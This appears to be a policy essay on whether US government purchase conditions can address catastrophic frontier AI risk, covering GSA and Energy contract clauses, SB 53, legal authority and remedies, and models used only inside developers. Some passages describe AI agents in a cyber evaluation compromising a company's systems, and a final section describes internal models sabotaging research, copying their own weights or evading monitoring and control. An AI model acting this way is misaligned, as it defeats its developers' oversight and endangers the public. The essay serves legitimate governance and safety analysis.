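# Frontier AI risks that government purchase conditions do not reach

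## What a government contract covers and what frontier AI laws try to prevent

Governments have two main ways to set safety rules for artificial intelligence. They can pass laws, which bind every developer within their jurisdiction, or they can buy AI and write terms into the contract. Both matter for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier laws are statutes aimed at catastrophic risk from these models. California already has one, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and comparable bills are pending in Congress. Federal purchasing is a quicker way to set rules, because an administration can change what it demands of sellers without waiting for a vote.

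A purchase condition is a requirement that a developer must meet to win, keep or be paid under a government contract. Such conditions depend on a sale, which limits their reach. A frontier model can be in use and cause harm well before anyone sells it, some models are never sold, and some developers never sell to a government. It is an open question how much of the danger comes from these cases.

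### From training run to government order

GPT-6 Astra is a good example to trace because OpenAI published dated accounts of what it did with the model before releasing it in September 2026.

Astra came out of a training run, the computation that creates a model or trains it further. OpenAI called the run its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs (specialized chips that do the computing) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Before Astra's release, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Astra took no part in the attack, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

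On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its Astra model, the level above "High" on its risk scale. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and said that government agencies would test the model.

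OpenAI also used Astra for real work within the company, which is called internal deployment. Before that use could start, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more broadly available to staff as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions first. General release began two days later. According to the launch wording quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), access would go to "a limited set of organizations" that day, then to paying ChatGPT users and customers of OpenAI's API and Amazon's cloud over the following days.

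On September 10, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced a new agreement with OpenAI that it expected to take effect on October 1. The agreement includes Astra among other tools and runs to the end of 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

OpenAI had a contract with the government before agencies could order Astra. GSA (2025) struck a deal with OpenAI in August 2025 at $1 per agency, and the deal expired on September 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on federal technology. OpenAI was therefore a government supplier for at least the last year before Astra's release, but agencies could not order Astra until September 2026 at the earliest. The exact date is hard to establish because agencies can get new models through existing arrangements. They got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for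 example, through a ChatGPT product that had already passed federal security review, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Some agencies may have gotten Astra the same way, under the expiring deal. By then OpenAI had trained Astra, tested it and used it internally.

The government can also examine a model without buying it. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements with frontier developers that let it evaluate models before public release. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the center has since become CAISSI. The agreements are voluntary, and no sale depends on them.

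### Who buys, and from whom

GSA negotiates prices and terms that agencies across the government can use. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with plans to build in Google's Gemini, and officials later announced plans to add models from OpenAI and xAI. Defense One (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million people were using the platform regularly by late April.

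An agency can order a frontier model from the developer, through a reseller, or through a cloud platform where it already has an account. The GSA agreement with OpenAI allows all three routes. An agency that orders through a cloud platform may deal mainly with Amazon or Microsoft, even though the model is OpenAI's.

Buying through a contractor puts the developer even further from the agency. CORAS, for example, offers agencies its own AI agents and decision-support software at a discount through GSA. An agency that orders such a service signs with CORAS, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes how one vendor may develop the model while another hosts it and a third builds it into the product. The firm that signs the contract is responsible for the whole service, even where it does not control the model, and it may depend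 on the developer to report changes and security incidents.

Contract terms apply further down this chain only if someone writes them into the next contract. GSA's current clause on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, requires contractors to pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud host and never handles an agency's files would seem to fall outside those duties, even though it made the model that everyone else in the chain is selling.

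### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

The fullest definition of the harm at issue is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk, under that statute, is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, where the developer materially contributed to that harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The incident has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

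- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a training run, even if it hasn't sold anything.

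The definition covers four activities, and OpenAI did all of them with Astra: it developed the model, stored it, used it internally and then deployed it. Only deployment involves giving the model to someone else, and the legislators defined it narrowly. It excludes giving a model to a third party mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it. A federal purchase is one kind of deployment, but most deployment has nothing to do with government.

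The statute does not weight the four activities, and the harmful conduct it lists is not spread evenly across them, so the share of risk outside deployment need not be three quarters. Help with a weapon usually requires a malicious user, and most potential users get access only at release (a thief who steals a stored model is the exception). A model can escape its developer's control wherever it runs with enough access to tools. OpenAI made a similar distinction for Astra's cyber abilities, separating misuse by malicious actors from unauthorized action by the model itself. It wrote that the danger of unauthorized action "applies to both internal development and external deployment."

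California's SB 53 does not count risk from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risk. It therefore leaves out risk from an agency's own lawful use of a model, where contract terms have the most control. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a purchase condition can override the state law as well as add to it.

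### The ARI proposal

The best-developed case for using contracts against these risks is a May 11, 2026 letter to President Trump from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). At the time, the White House was reportedly planning to screen frontier models before release in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker to carry out (Godoy, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, Reuters).

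ARI wanted the review to select developers rather than individual models. It would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Affiliates would count together, so that a company could not avoid the review by restructuring. ARI argued that a system's abilities now depend on the software and computing power around the model as well as on the model itself, and that any threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date.

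The tests would first cover cyberattack capability, then chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI listed other subjects to consider, including deceptive behavior toward overseers, self-replication, and "high impact internal deployment." CAISI would supply the technical expertise.

To enforce the evaluation, ARI proposed making federal contracts conditional on the developer having completed it and received "a greenlight for release." In the same letter, ARI also called for mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and for Congress to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

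ARI also conceded the main objection to its own gate, which is that serious security incidents can happen whether or not a developer has released the model. It took the unauthorized access to Mythos as proof. ARI therefore called gates before release "necessary but insufficient" and asked for incident reporting that would apply regardless of deployment. The concession is fair, and the problem is broader than the Mythos example suggests, because a review that ends in approval for release would not normally cover a model the developer plans to keep in-house, even with internal deployment on the list of subjects.

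The administration chose a voluntary scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A House bill of November 10 would require reviews before deployment. ARI's contract condition is still a proposal. In October, the group also proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI internally to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

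### Three kinds of condition

Whether a contract term could have touched Astra before September depends on what the term is about. Three kinds need separate names.

- A delivery condition concerns the copy or service that the agency receives, or AI that a contractor uses to perform the contract. Example: a contractor may not train its models on government data.
- A model condition concerns the model on sale, whoever else uses it. Example: the model must pass a government test before its public release.
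- A firm-wide condition concerns the seller's conduct in general, including work unrelated to the contract. Example: the seller must report every serious incident in any of its training runs.

The GSA clause, in force since October 19, bans training with government data and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents that may affect that data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The June draft covered any contract in which a language model would process government data. GSA narrowed the final clause to purchases of systems in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause generally does not cover a contractor's back-office use of AI.

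Some terms are harder to classify. In October the Pentagon issued contract language requiring "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models, as described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. This is better described as a delivery condition, although it sounds like a model condition, because a seller could presumably comply by adjusting only the version that the Pentagon uses.

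ARI's own proposal has a more important ambiguity. If each contract depends on a greenlight for the model being sold, the condition applies only to that model. If a company that fails one review becomes ineligible for every contract, which is how Godoy's report reads, the condition is nearly firm-wide and a developer has far more at stake.

### The argument in premises

The case that contract terms leave a gap runs as follows.

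1. A purchase condition binds only those who sign the contract, and suppliers who accept the same term further down the chain.
2. It covers only what the contract can lawfully address.
3. Much of the risk that frontier laws target arises elsewhere, at developers who have signed nothing or in activities that the contract cannot address.
4. So a share of the targeted risk stays untouched.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak as stated. Hardly anyone would deny that purchase conditions leave some share of the risk untouched, and ARI has said as much about its own gate. The size of that share matters more, and it depends on the claim that much of the risk arises elsewhere. That claim is empirical and could be wrong. If nearly all the danger came from customers misusing models on general sale, and the developers of those models all sold to the federal government, a good test before release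 would cover most of it.

The share of the targeted risk that arises where a contract condition does not apply also varies with the condition. A delivery condition could not have applied to Astra until an agency could order the model. A condition requiring a test before release would have applied earlier, though still after much of the training and only because OpenAI meant to release Astra. A firm-wide condition in the August 2025 agreement could in principle have covered at least the last year of work on Astra, provided that procurement law allowed it. None of the three would have bound a developer with no government contract.

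A risk is "untouched" here if no contract term requires the company to reduce it. Such a risk may still fall, because a company that tightens its security to satisfy one customer may well tighten it for everyone.

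## How far a purchase condition can reach

The first two premises of the gap argument concern whom a purchase condition binds and what it can lawfully cover. Both hold up, but the law allows broader conditions than today's AI clauses suggest. The federal government has used contracts to influence how companies hire, what they charge and whose network equipment they use, even in parts of the business that do no government work. GSA and the Department of Energy wrote much narrower clauses for AI, mostly by choice.

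### The GSA and Energy clauses

GSA narrowed its clause, 552.239-7001, considerably before finalizing it. The March 2026 draft covered any AI that a company provided to the government or used in performing the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). In June, GSA limited the clause to large language models. The final text of September 28 exempts back-office use unless agency staff can use the tool or the contracting officer (the official who signs and manages the contract) decides otherwise.

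The clause is in force, but its legal status is provisional. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation without waiting for a new rule. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers may also add it to older contracts. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the formal rulemaking as a separate process that was still unfinished in mid-November. GSA had scheduled a November 6 update to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the main catalogue of pre-negotiated commercial contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

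Most of the clause is about government data, but FedScoop and Legal 500 describe a few terms that concern the model itself:

- The contractor must tell the agency within seven days about a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails.
- It must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model.
- The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
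- The government may suspend its own use of the model at any time.

The right to test comes closest to what frontier laws try to do. The word "safety" is broad enough to let an agency check whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. But the clause doesn't require the agency to test, and the published accounts of it mention no pass mark. GSA's June draft would have required notice of any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data, but the final reporting duty covers only the contract's own model and data, according to Mondaq. If one of the developer's research models broke out of its test environment and attacked a hospital, the developer would not have to report it under this clause.

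Energy's clause has a different origin. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) explains that the clause implements a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and a resulting White House budget office memo. Contractors must keep the AI they provide truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, test it for bias, document its known risks and give advance notice of changes likely to affect the safety of its outputs.

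The term that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk is a duty to describe, if the government asks, the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed." Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The clause doesn't specify which dangers the red-teaming must cover. A developer that had never tested whether its model would help with pathogens could apparently say so and still comply with this term.

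No term concerning catastrophic risk appears in Energy's clause or in the published analyses of GSA's. Some recent purchasing policy even pushes toward fewer safeguards. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. GSA's March draft had a similar ban on refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies.

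### Who is bound further down the chain

GSA and Energy chose different triggers for passing terms down to subcontractors. GSA's terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data, an approach the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for in the summer's public comments. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote.

Andrews's principle makes sense for data protection but fits catastrophic risk badly, because that risk depends heavily on how the developer trained, tested and secured the model.

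The Department of Energy's clause passes down to "all subcontractors at all tiers," with no test based on data. On paper that is much broader, although a developer that licenses its model on standard commercial terms might argue that it is a supplier, not a subcontractor. The clause also excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The department attributed this exception to the difficulty of applying the policy to research and promised further guidance.

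GSA's March draft went further. It would have made the company that signed the contract responsible for the compliance of every upstream provider, including those that were not its subcontractors. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called this a "David and Goliath problem" in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026). Her example is a small company that sells a document analysis tool built on Anthropic's Claude. The company would have had to answer for Anthropic's conduct, with no practical way to verify it and little leverage if Anthropic refused to cooperate.

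Her objection is convincing, and it also shows why the first premise still holds. A government can punish the seller for what the developer does, and the seller may then demand promises from the developer. If the developer declines, the government has a claim under that contract only against the small seller, not the large developer. GSA dropped this design, and the seller must now make only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

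### A required test before release

A purchase condition on the model itself can protect people who never deal with the government, because developers usually sell much the same model to everyone. Suppose agencies could buy a model only if, before its public release, it had passed a federal test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The developer would have to fix any problem the test found before releasing the model, and private subscribers would benefit as much as agencies.

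This kind of condition also avoids the trouble with subcontractors. The government can write it as a rule that forbids its own agencies to order an untested model from any seller. The developer does not have to sign anything and only has to decide whether it wants federal customers, including those who buy through resellers and cloud platforms. Federal security review of cloud services already works roughly this way.

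The protection depends on how the condition is drafted. If a developer that fails the test loses only its federal orders, it can still release the model to everyone else. ARI's "greenlight" sounds like a decision about public release, but a developer could ignore a refusal if the only penalty were the loss of contracts. The largest developers may tolerate that loss. Tillipman notes that federal contracts bring leading AI companies only a small fraction of their commercial revenue, and she doubts whether those companies would accept even GSA's March terms.

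Which version of a model gets tested also matters, because its behavior depends partly on the filters and instructions around it, and the developer can change these for each customer. The Pentagon has asked for models with fewer usage restrictions, so an agency could receive a version that refuses less than the public one. A test of either version would then give limited reassurance about the other. Testing the underlying model with its safeguards off would avoid this problem, but that requires deeper access and more trust.

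Safeguards can also change after the test. Under GSA's seven-day notice, the agency would learn of a weakened guardrail on a shared model, which affects every customer. The agency can respond by suspending its own use, but it can't order the developer to restore the guardrail for the public.

Even a well-drafted purchase test happens too late to prevent a theft or an accident during training, and it doesn't cover models that the developer keeps in-house.

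### Conditions on the whole company

Firm-wide conditions sound extreme, but Congress and several presidents have imposed them.

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 is the clearest current example of how far a purchase condition can reach. Part A of its ban stops agencies from buying certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese companies. Part B, in paragraph (a)(1)(B), also bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, even if that system has nothing to do with federal work. A company that sells office chairs to the government can lose its eligibility because of the network equipment in its warehouse.

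Part B has limits that matter for drafting AI conditions. The seller bases its declaration on a "reasonable inquiry" into the information it already has, and need not commission an audit. Contractors don't have to pass Part B on to subcontractors. Under the 2020 implementing rule, Part B covers the company that makes the offer but not its parents or affiliates. If an AI condition had the same gap, a developer could sell to agencies through one subsidiary and train its models in another. ARI's proposal to count affiliates together would close that gap.

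Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, prohibited employment discrimination by federal contractors and required them to take affirmative action. It generally applied to their whole workforce, including people who never worked on a government contract. An office in the Labor Department audited contractors' compliance, and the department estimated that these companies employed around a fifth of American workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the same document, he told agencies to require contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law, a condition that also applies to the whole firm.

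A third example deals with AI directly. In June 2026 the White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the heads of the defense, intelligence, energy and homeland security agencies, among others. It directs agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). LexBlog's repost of that alert, under the same title (2026), specifies that the conduct must be repeated and that the policies are those in the memorandum's second section.

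NSPM-11 applies to the company instead of the product, so it is a firm-wide condition. But it is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Its main purpose is to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, and a policy of ending contracts over a pattern of conduct does not specify what a developer must test, secure or report. An administration with different priorities could, however, use the same mechanism against a developer that repeatedly had dangerous incidents in training.

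These precedents weaken the second premise. A contract condition does not have to concern the thing sold, so a government could write one that covers training runs or internal models. The remaining limits come from the legal authority of whoever writes the condition.

### Who has the authority to write one

A president who sets contract terms without specific permission from Congress usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act's purpose is an economical and efficient system of federal procurement, and it allows the president to set policies for carrying it out. The dispute is over which contract terms that purpose can justify.

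The court decision that let purchase conditions reach furthest was *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter wanted companies to follow voluntary limits on wage and price increases, and he denied larger federal contracts to those that would not certify compliance. Unions sued. The full federal appeals court in Washington sided with Carter because it found a close enough link, or "nexus," between the order and the aims of economy and efficiency. If contractors held down wages and prices, the government could expect to pay less. The limits applied to a company's pay and prices in general, so the court upheld something close to a firm-wide condition.

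Two years later, another appeals court was stricter. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Labor Department tried to apply Executive Order 11246 to insurers because they sold workers' compensation coverage to federal contractors. The court found the link to procurement too weak. The case is directly relevant to AI supply chains, where a developer may be several contracts away from the agency.

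Courts then split over the vaccine mandate for contractors. In September 2021, President Joe Biden required contractors to follow federal COVID-19 guidance, which included vaccination for covered employees. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate, but only as it applied to the states and parties before them. The Sixth Circuit read the 1949 act as a power to make the government's own purchasing efficient, not its contractors' businesses. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden revoked it the next month, the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

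An executive order on internal AI models would face the same dispute. The government could argue, following *Kahn*, that poor security at a developer endangers agency data, that flaws introduced in training can persist in the copy an agency receives, and that a developer dealing with a disaster may fail to deliver. Those links seem at least as close as the one between Carter's wage limits and federal costs. The Sixth Circuit's reading would still be a serious obstacle, because a safety rule for models that the government never buys closely resembles a rule about how contractors run their businesses.

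A condition's link to the purchase is strongest when it covers security and incident reporting, because the agency needs that information to judge its own exposure. The link is weakest for limits on a research model that will never become a product. A court's ruling might also depend on where the developer sued.

Federal purchasing rules are a further obstacle for commercial products, because they generally direct agencies toward the terms that ordinary customers get. Tillipman explains that the rules limit added terms that conflict with customary commercial practice, unless a statute requires them or officials approve a waiver. This limit could rule out safety conditions on models the government will never use, since few ordinary customers get to set such conditions.

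Congress avoids most of these problems. It doesn't need to show a nexus to the 1949 act, because it can give agencies new authority or order them to include a term. In 2020, for example, a federal court in Texas upheld Section 889 against a challenge from Huawei, which had argued, among other things, that Congress had singled it out for punishment without trial. A statute also lasts longer, because repealing it takes an act of Congress, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone, as happened to Executive Order 11246 after almost 60 years. But once Congress is prepared to legislate about internal models, it could regulate them directly and cover developers that never sell to the government.

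### Conditions that touch speech

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government, including Congress, may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it is free to withhold that benefit.

The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the condition violated the First Amendment. The government may decide what its money pays for, but this condition governed what the groups could say on their own time and with their own money.

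The case was about grants, but the Court has also protected government contractors from retaliation for speech, in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). A firm-wide condition is vulnerable because it covers activity outside the purchase, but only if it affects speech or other protected rights. A requirement to lock down model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to keep logs of a training run is mainly about conduct. A requirement to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk would be much easier to challenge, and a requirement to file confidential incident reports probably falls in between.

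NSPM-11 looks more open to legal challenge than a technical safety clause would be, because a company's "pattern of conduct" could include public criticism or its stated limits on how customers may use its models. Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from Pentagon work grew out of such limits.

### What a breach can cost

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it is inadequate for military AI. Tillipman writes that contracts bind only the parties that signed them, and that those parties can rewrite them without public deliberation. She points to OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon, where OpenAI announced changes to the surveillance terms within days, after a public backlash, and CEO Sam Altman posted them on social media. She also argues that enforcement comes too late, because if the government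 misuses a model, the vendor must usually keep performing the contract and seek money afterward.

Her article is mainly about vendors trying to restrain the government. When the government tries to restrain a vendor, some of the problems she describes disappear, because the government can terminate a contract on its own initiative and a vendor often can't. Her points about signatories and late enforcement still apply. An agency that learns about a dangerous training run after the fact can penalize the developer in many ways but can do very little to undo the harm.

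Termination is the simplest remedy. Federal contracts generally let the government terminate "for convenience," without proving a breach, though it usually pays for work already done. Termination for cause is harsher on the company. GSA's clause makes the contractor liable for some of the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the affected order. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor first gets written notice and time to correct the problem. The department can then withhold payment, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate.

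Officials can take the more serious step of debarring a company, which makes it ineligible for new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Debarment is meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, and the rules forbid using it as punishment. A company can therefore argue that it has fixed the problem and should be eligible again.

The government's dependence makes both threats less credible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw. In February, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but by October GSA was expanding its Claude agreement with a 40 percent discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

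The False Claims Act is the remedy most likely to worry a company's lawyers. It makes a company liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money, with triple damages and a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. Whistleblower suits matter for internal AI models because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own safety rules.

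The false statement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Energy's clause calls its requirements material, which helps, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is not enough. If officials learn of a breach and keep paying, the company has strong evidence that they didn't consider the breach important.

None of these remedies normally stops a training run. Termination ends a sale, suspension of use turns off the agency's access, and debarment blocks future orders. A False Claims Act case leads to a payment, often years later.

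A court order is the one possible exception. Executive Order 11246 allowed the Labor Department to refer contractors to the Justice Department, which could sue to make them comply. In the 1970s, the Justice Department sued New Orleans Public Service, a utility that sold power to federal facilities and refused to accept the nondiscrimination terms. A contract could in theory include a promise to stop training under specified conditions, which the government could ask a judge to enforce. But the utility's case was still in the courts in the 1980s, and a large training run may last only months. If speed matters, the government needs a statute that lets officials act before a court rules.

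### A safety framework for every internal model

Consider a short clause that would apply where GSA's does not:

*The contractor will maintain and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk from every frontier model it develops, including models used only within the company.*

A single agency could ask for this when negotiating a deal. The Pentagon would have the most freedom, because it buys some AI through "other transaction" agreements. These fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, and the two sides negotiate most of the terms. Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement, which had a ceiling of $200 million, was one of them. A term the developer agrees to raises few questions about the agency's authority, but it would bind only that developer for the length of that deal.

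GSA could use a class deviation to put the clause into many more contracts within months, as it did with its data clause. It would then have to defend the clause's link to procurement and its departure from commercial terms. An executive order could cover the whole executive branch, but it would have the same legal weakness and would last only as long as presidents supported it. A statute modeled on Section 889 would be the most secure, and Congress could extend it to affiliates.

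Checking compliance is harder than writing the clause. A contracting officer can confirm that a document exists, but to judge whether the company follows it, the officer would need to know which models the company has trained, what they can do and who has access to them. CAISI, the federal testing center, has relevant expertise, but this clause would give it no right to inspect anything. The drafters would need to add a right of access to records, staff and perhaps the models. A permanent office audited compliance with Executive Order 11246, and a serious AI condition would need something similar.

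Without inspectors, the government would depend on what companies declare. GSA's clause already lets contractors use attestations and existing audit material to show that their subcontractors comply, and Section 889 also relies on a declaration. A false declaration is useful evidence if a whistleblower comes forward, but officials would learn little from honest declarations, even huge numbers of them, about whether the frameworks were any good.

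Vague wording also makes a condition hard to enforce. "Managing catastrophic risk" could describe a strict procedure or a few loose promises. GSA had this problem with its ideological terms. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. A court is unlikely to find that a company knowingly lied about meeting a standard without a clear definition. More specific duties, such as testing each internal model for cyberattack capability before staff may use it, would be easier to enforce but would go out of date sooner.

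How much a developer owes for a breach depends heavily on how much the government has paid. OpenAI's 2025 deal with GSA charged each agency $1, so triple damages on that amount would be trivial. The penalties for each false claim would matter more. At 2025 rates they run from roughly $14,000 to $28,600, so a developer that sent a false invoice every month for two years would face at most about $690,000 in penalties.

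If the clause were in a $200 million agreement and the government had paid the full amount, triple damages could in theory reach $600 million. That is more than a year of AI revenue for a company at the lower end of ARI's proposed threshold. The developer would argue for far less because the government received a working model and lost little from a broken promise about a different one. Courts have sometimes treated the whole price as the loss when the government would not have signed if it had known the truth, but that is hard to show if the agency kept using the model after learning of the breach.

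A developer could also avoid these conditions by letting the contract lapse. Its duty to maintain the framework would then end, even if it was still running the internal model, unless the contract included a term that outlasts the sale.

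## Models used only inside the company

A contract term on internal models is worth the legal difficulty only if those models can cause serious harm before anyone buys them. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish relevant figures and accounts of incidents. Outsiders have checked little of this material, and the most serious scenarios researchers describe are still hypothetical.

### What counts as internal deployment

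A company deploys a model internally when its staff or its other AI systems use the model for real work, such as writing code, designing experiments or producing training data for the next model. In testing, the company runs the model to learn about it rather than to use its output. External release begins when people outside the company can use the model for their own purposes, even if there are only a dozen of them.

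Researchers disagree about whether a model on sale can also count as an internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) uses the term only for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization." On that definition, internal deployment ends when the model is released, even if engineers keep using it as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) counts any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, meaning work that shapes its research or core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it.

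*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate definition, which covers unreleased models and released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. This definition is the most useful for judging contract terms because it identifies the cases where an agency would learn least about what the company is running by checking the product.

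In practice, testing and use overlap. OpenAI used and safety-tested GPT-4 internally for about six months without separating the two. Stix and colleagues add that developers may learn much of what a model can do only after staff start relying on it. If a purchase condition took effect at "internal deployment", a company would therefore have a reason to keep calling the early months a test.

### Fewer refusals and more access

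Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply even with harmful ones. These versions are useful because refusals can hide what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. But an employee with access to such a version would not have to get around refusals to misuse it.

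Internal models can also reach systems that customers never touch. Stix and colleagues divide the models' permissions into reading, writing and executing. A model that reviews the company's code can read its most sensitive algorithms and learn how its monitoring works. If the model also writes code, it may shape how the company trains the next model. Permission to execute could let it start experiments on the company's chips or merge its own changes without waiting for a person to approve them.

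Stix and colleagues had no public evidence in 2025 about which of these permissions companies granted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since described one case. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and little other information. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. An agent that can do this is useful to the company, and it also has access to the systems used to build the next model.

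Few outsiders can observe models used only inside the company. Independent researchers can open an account and look for faults in a model that is on sale, but they can't do this with an internal one. Commercial pressure to make internal models safe is also weaker. Stix and colleagues note that developers invest in safety partly to protect their reputation and make a better product for customers, and neither motive applies as strongly to a tool for staff.

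Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine their internal systems, but this access depends on each company's consent. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first such review to cover several companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees.

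### How an internal model could cause harm

In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Delaney and colleagues identify two sources of these risks, which they call threat vectors: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an insider, meaning an employee or contractor with privileged access. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, use a model directly for something like a bioweapon or a large cyberattack, or copy the model's weights out of the company.

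For each source, Delaney and colleagues ask whether the model or person could do the harm and hide it (means), would be inclined to (motive), and would have the chance given the company's access controls and monitoring (opportunity). The taxonomy leaves out honest mistakes, such as faulty code from a model that attempted a task that was too hard for it.

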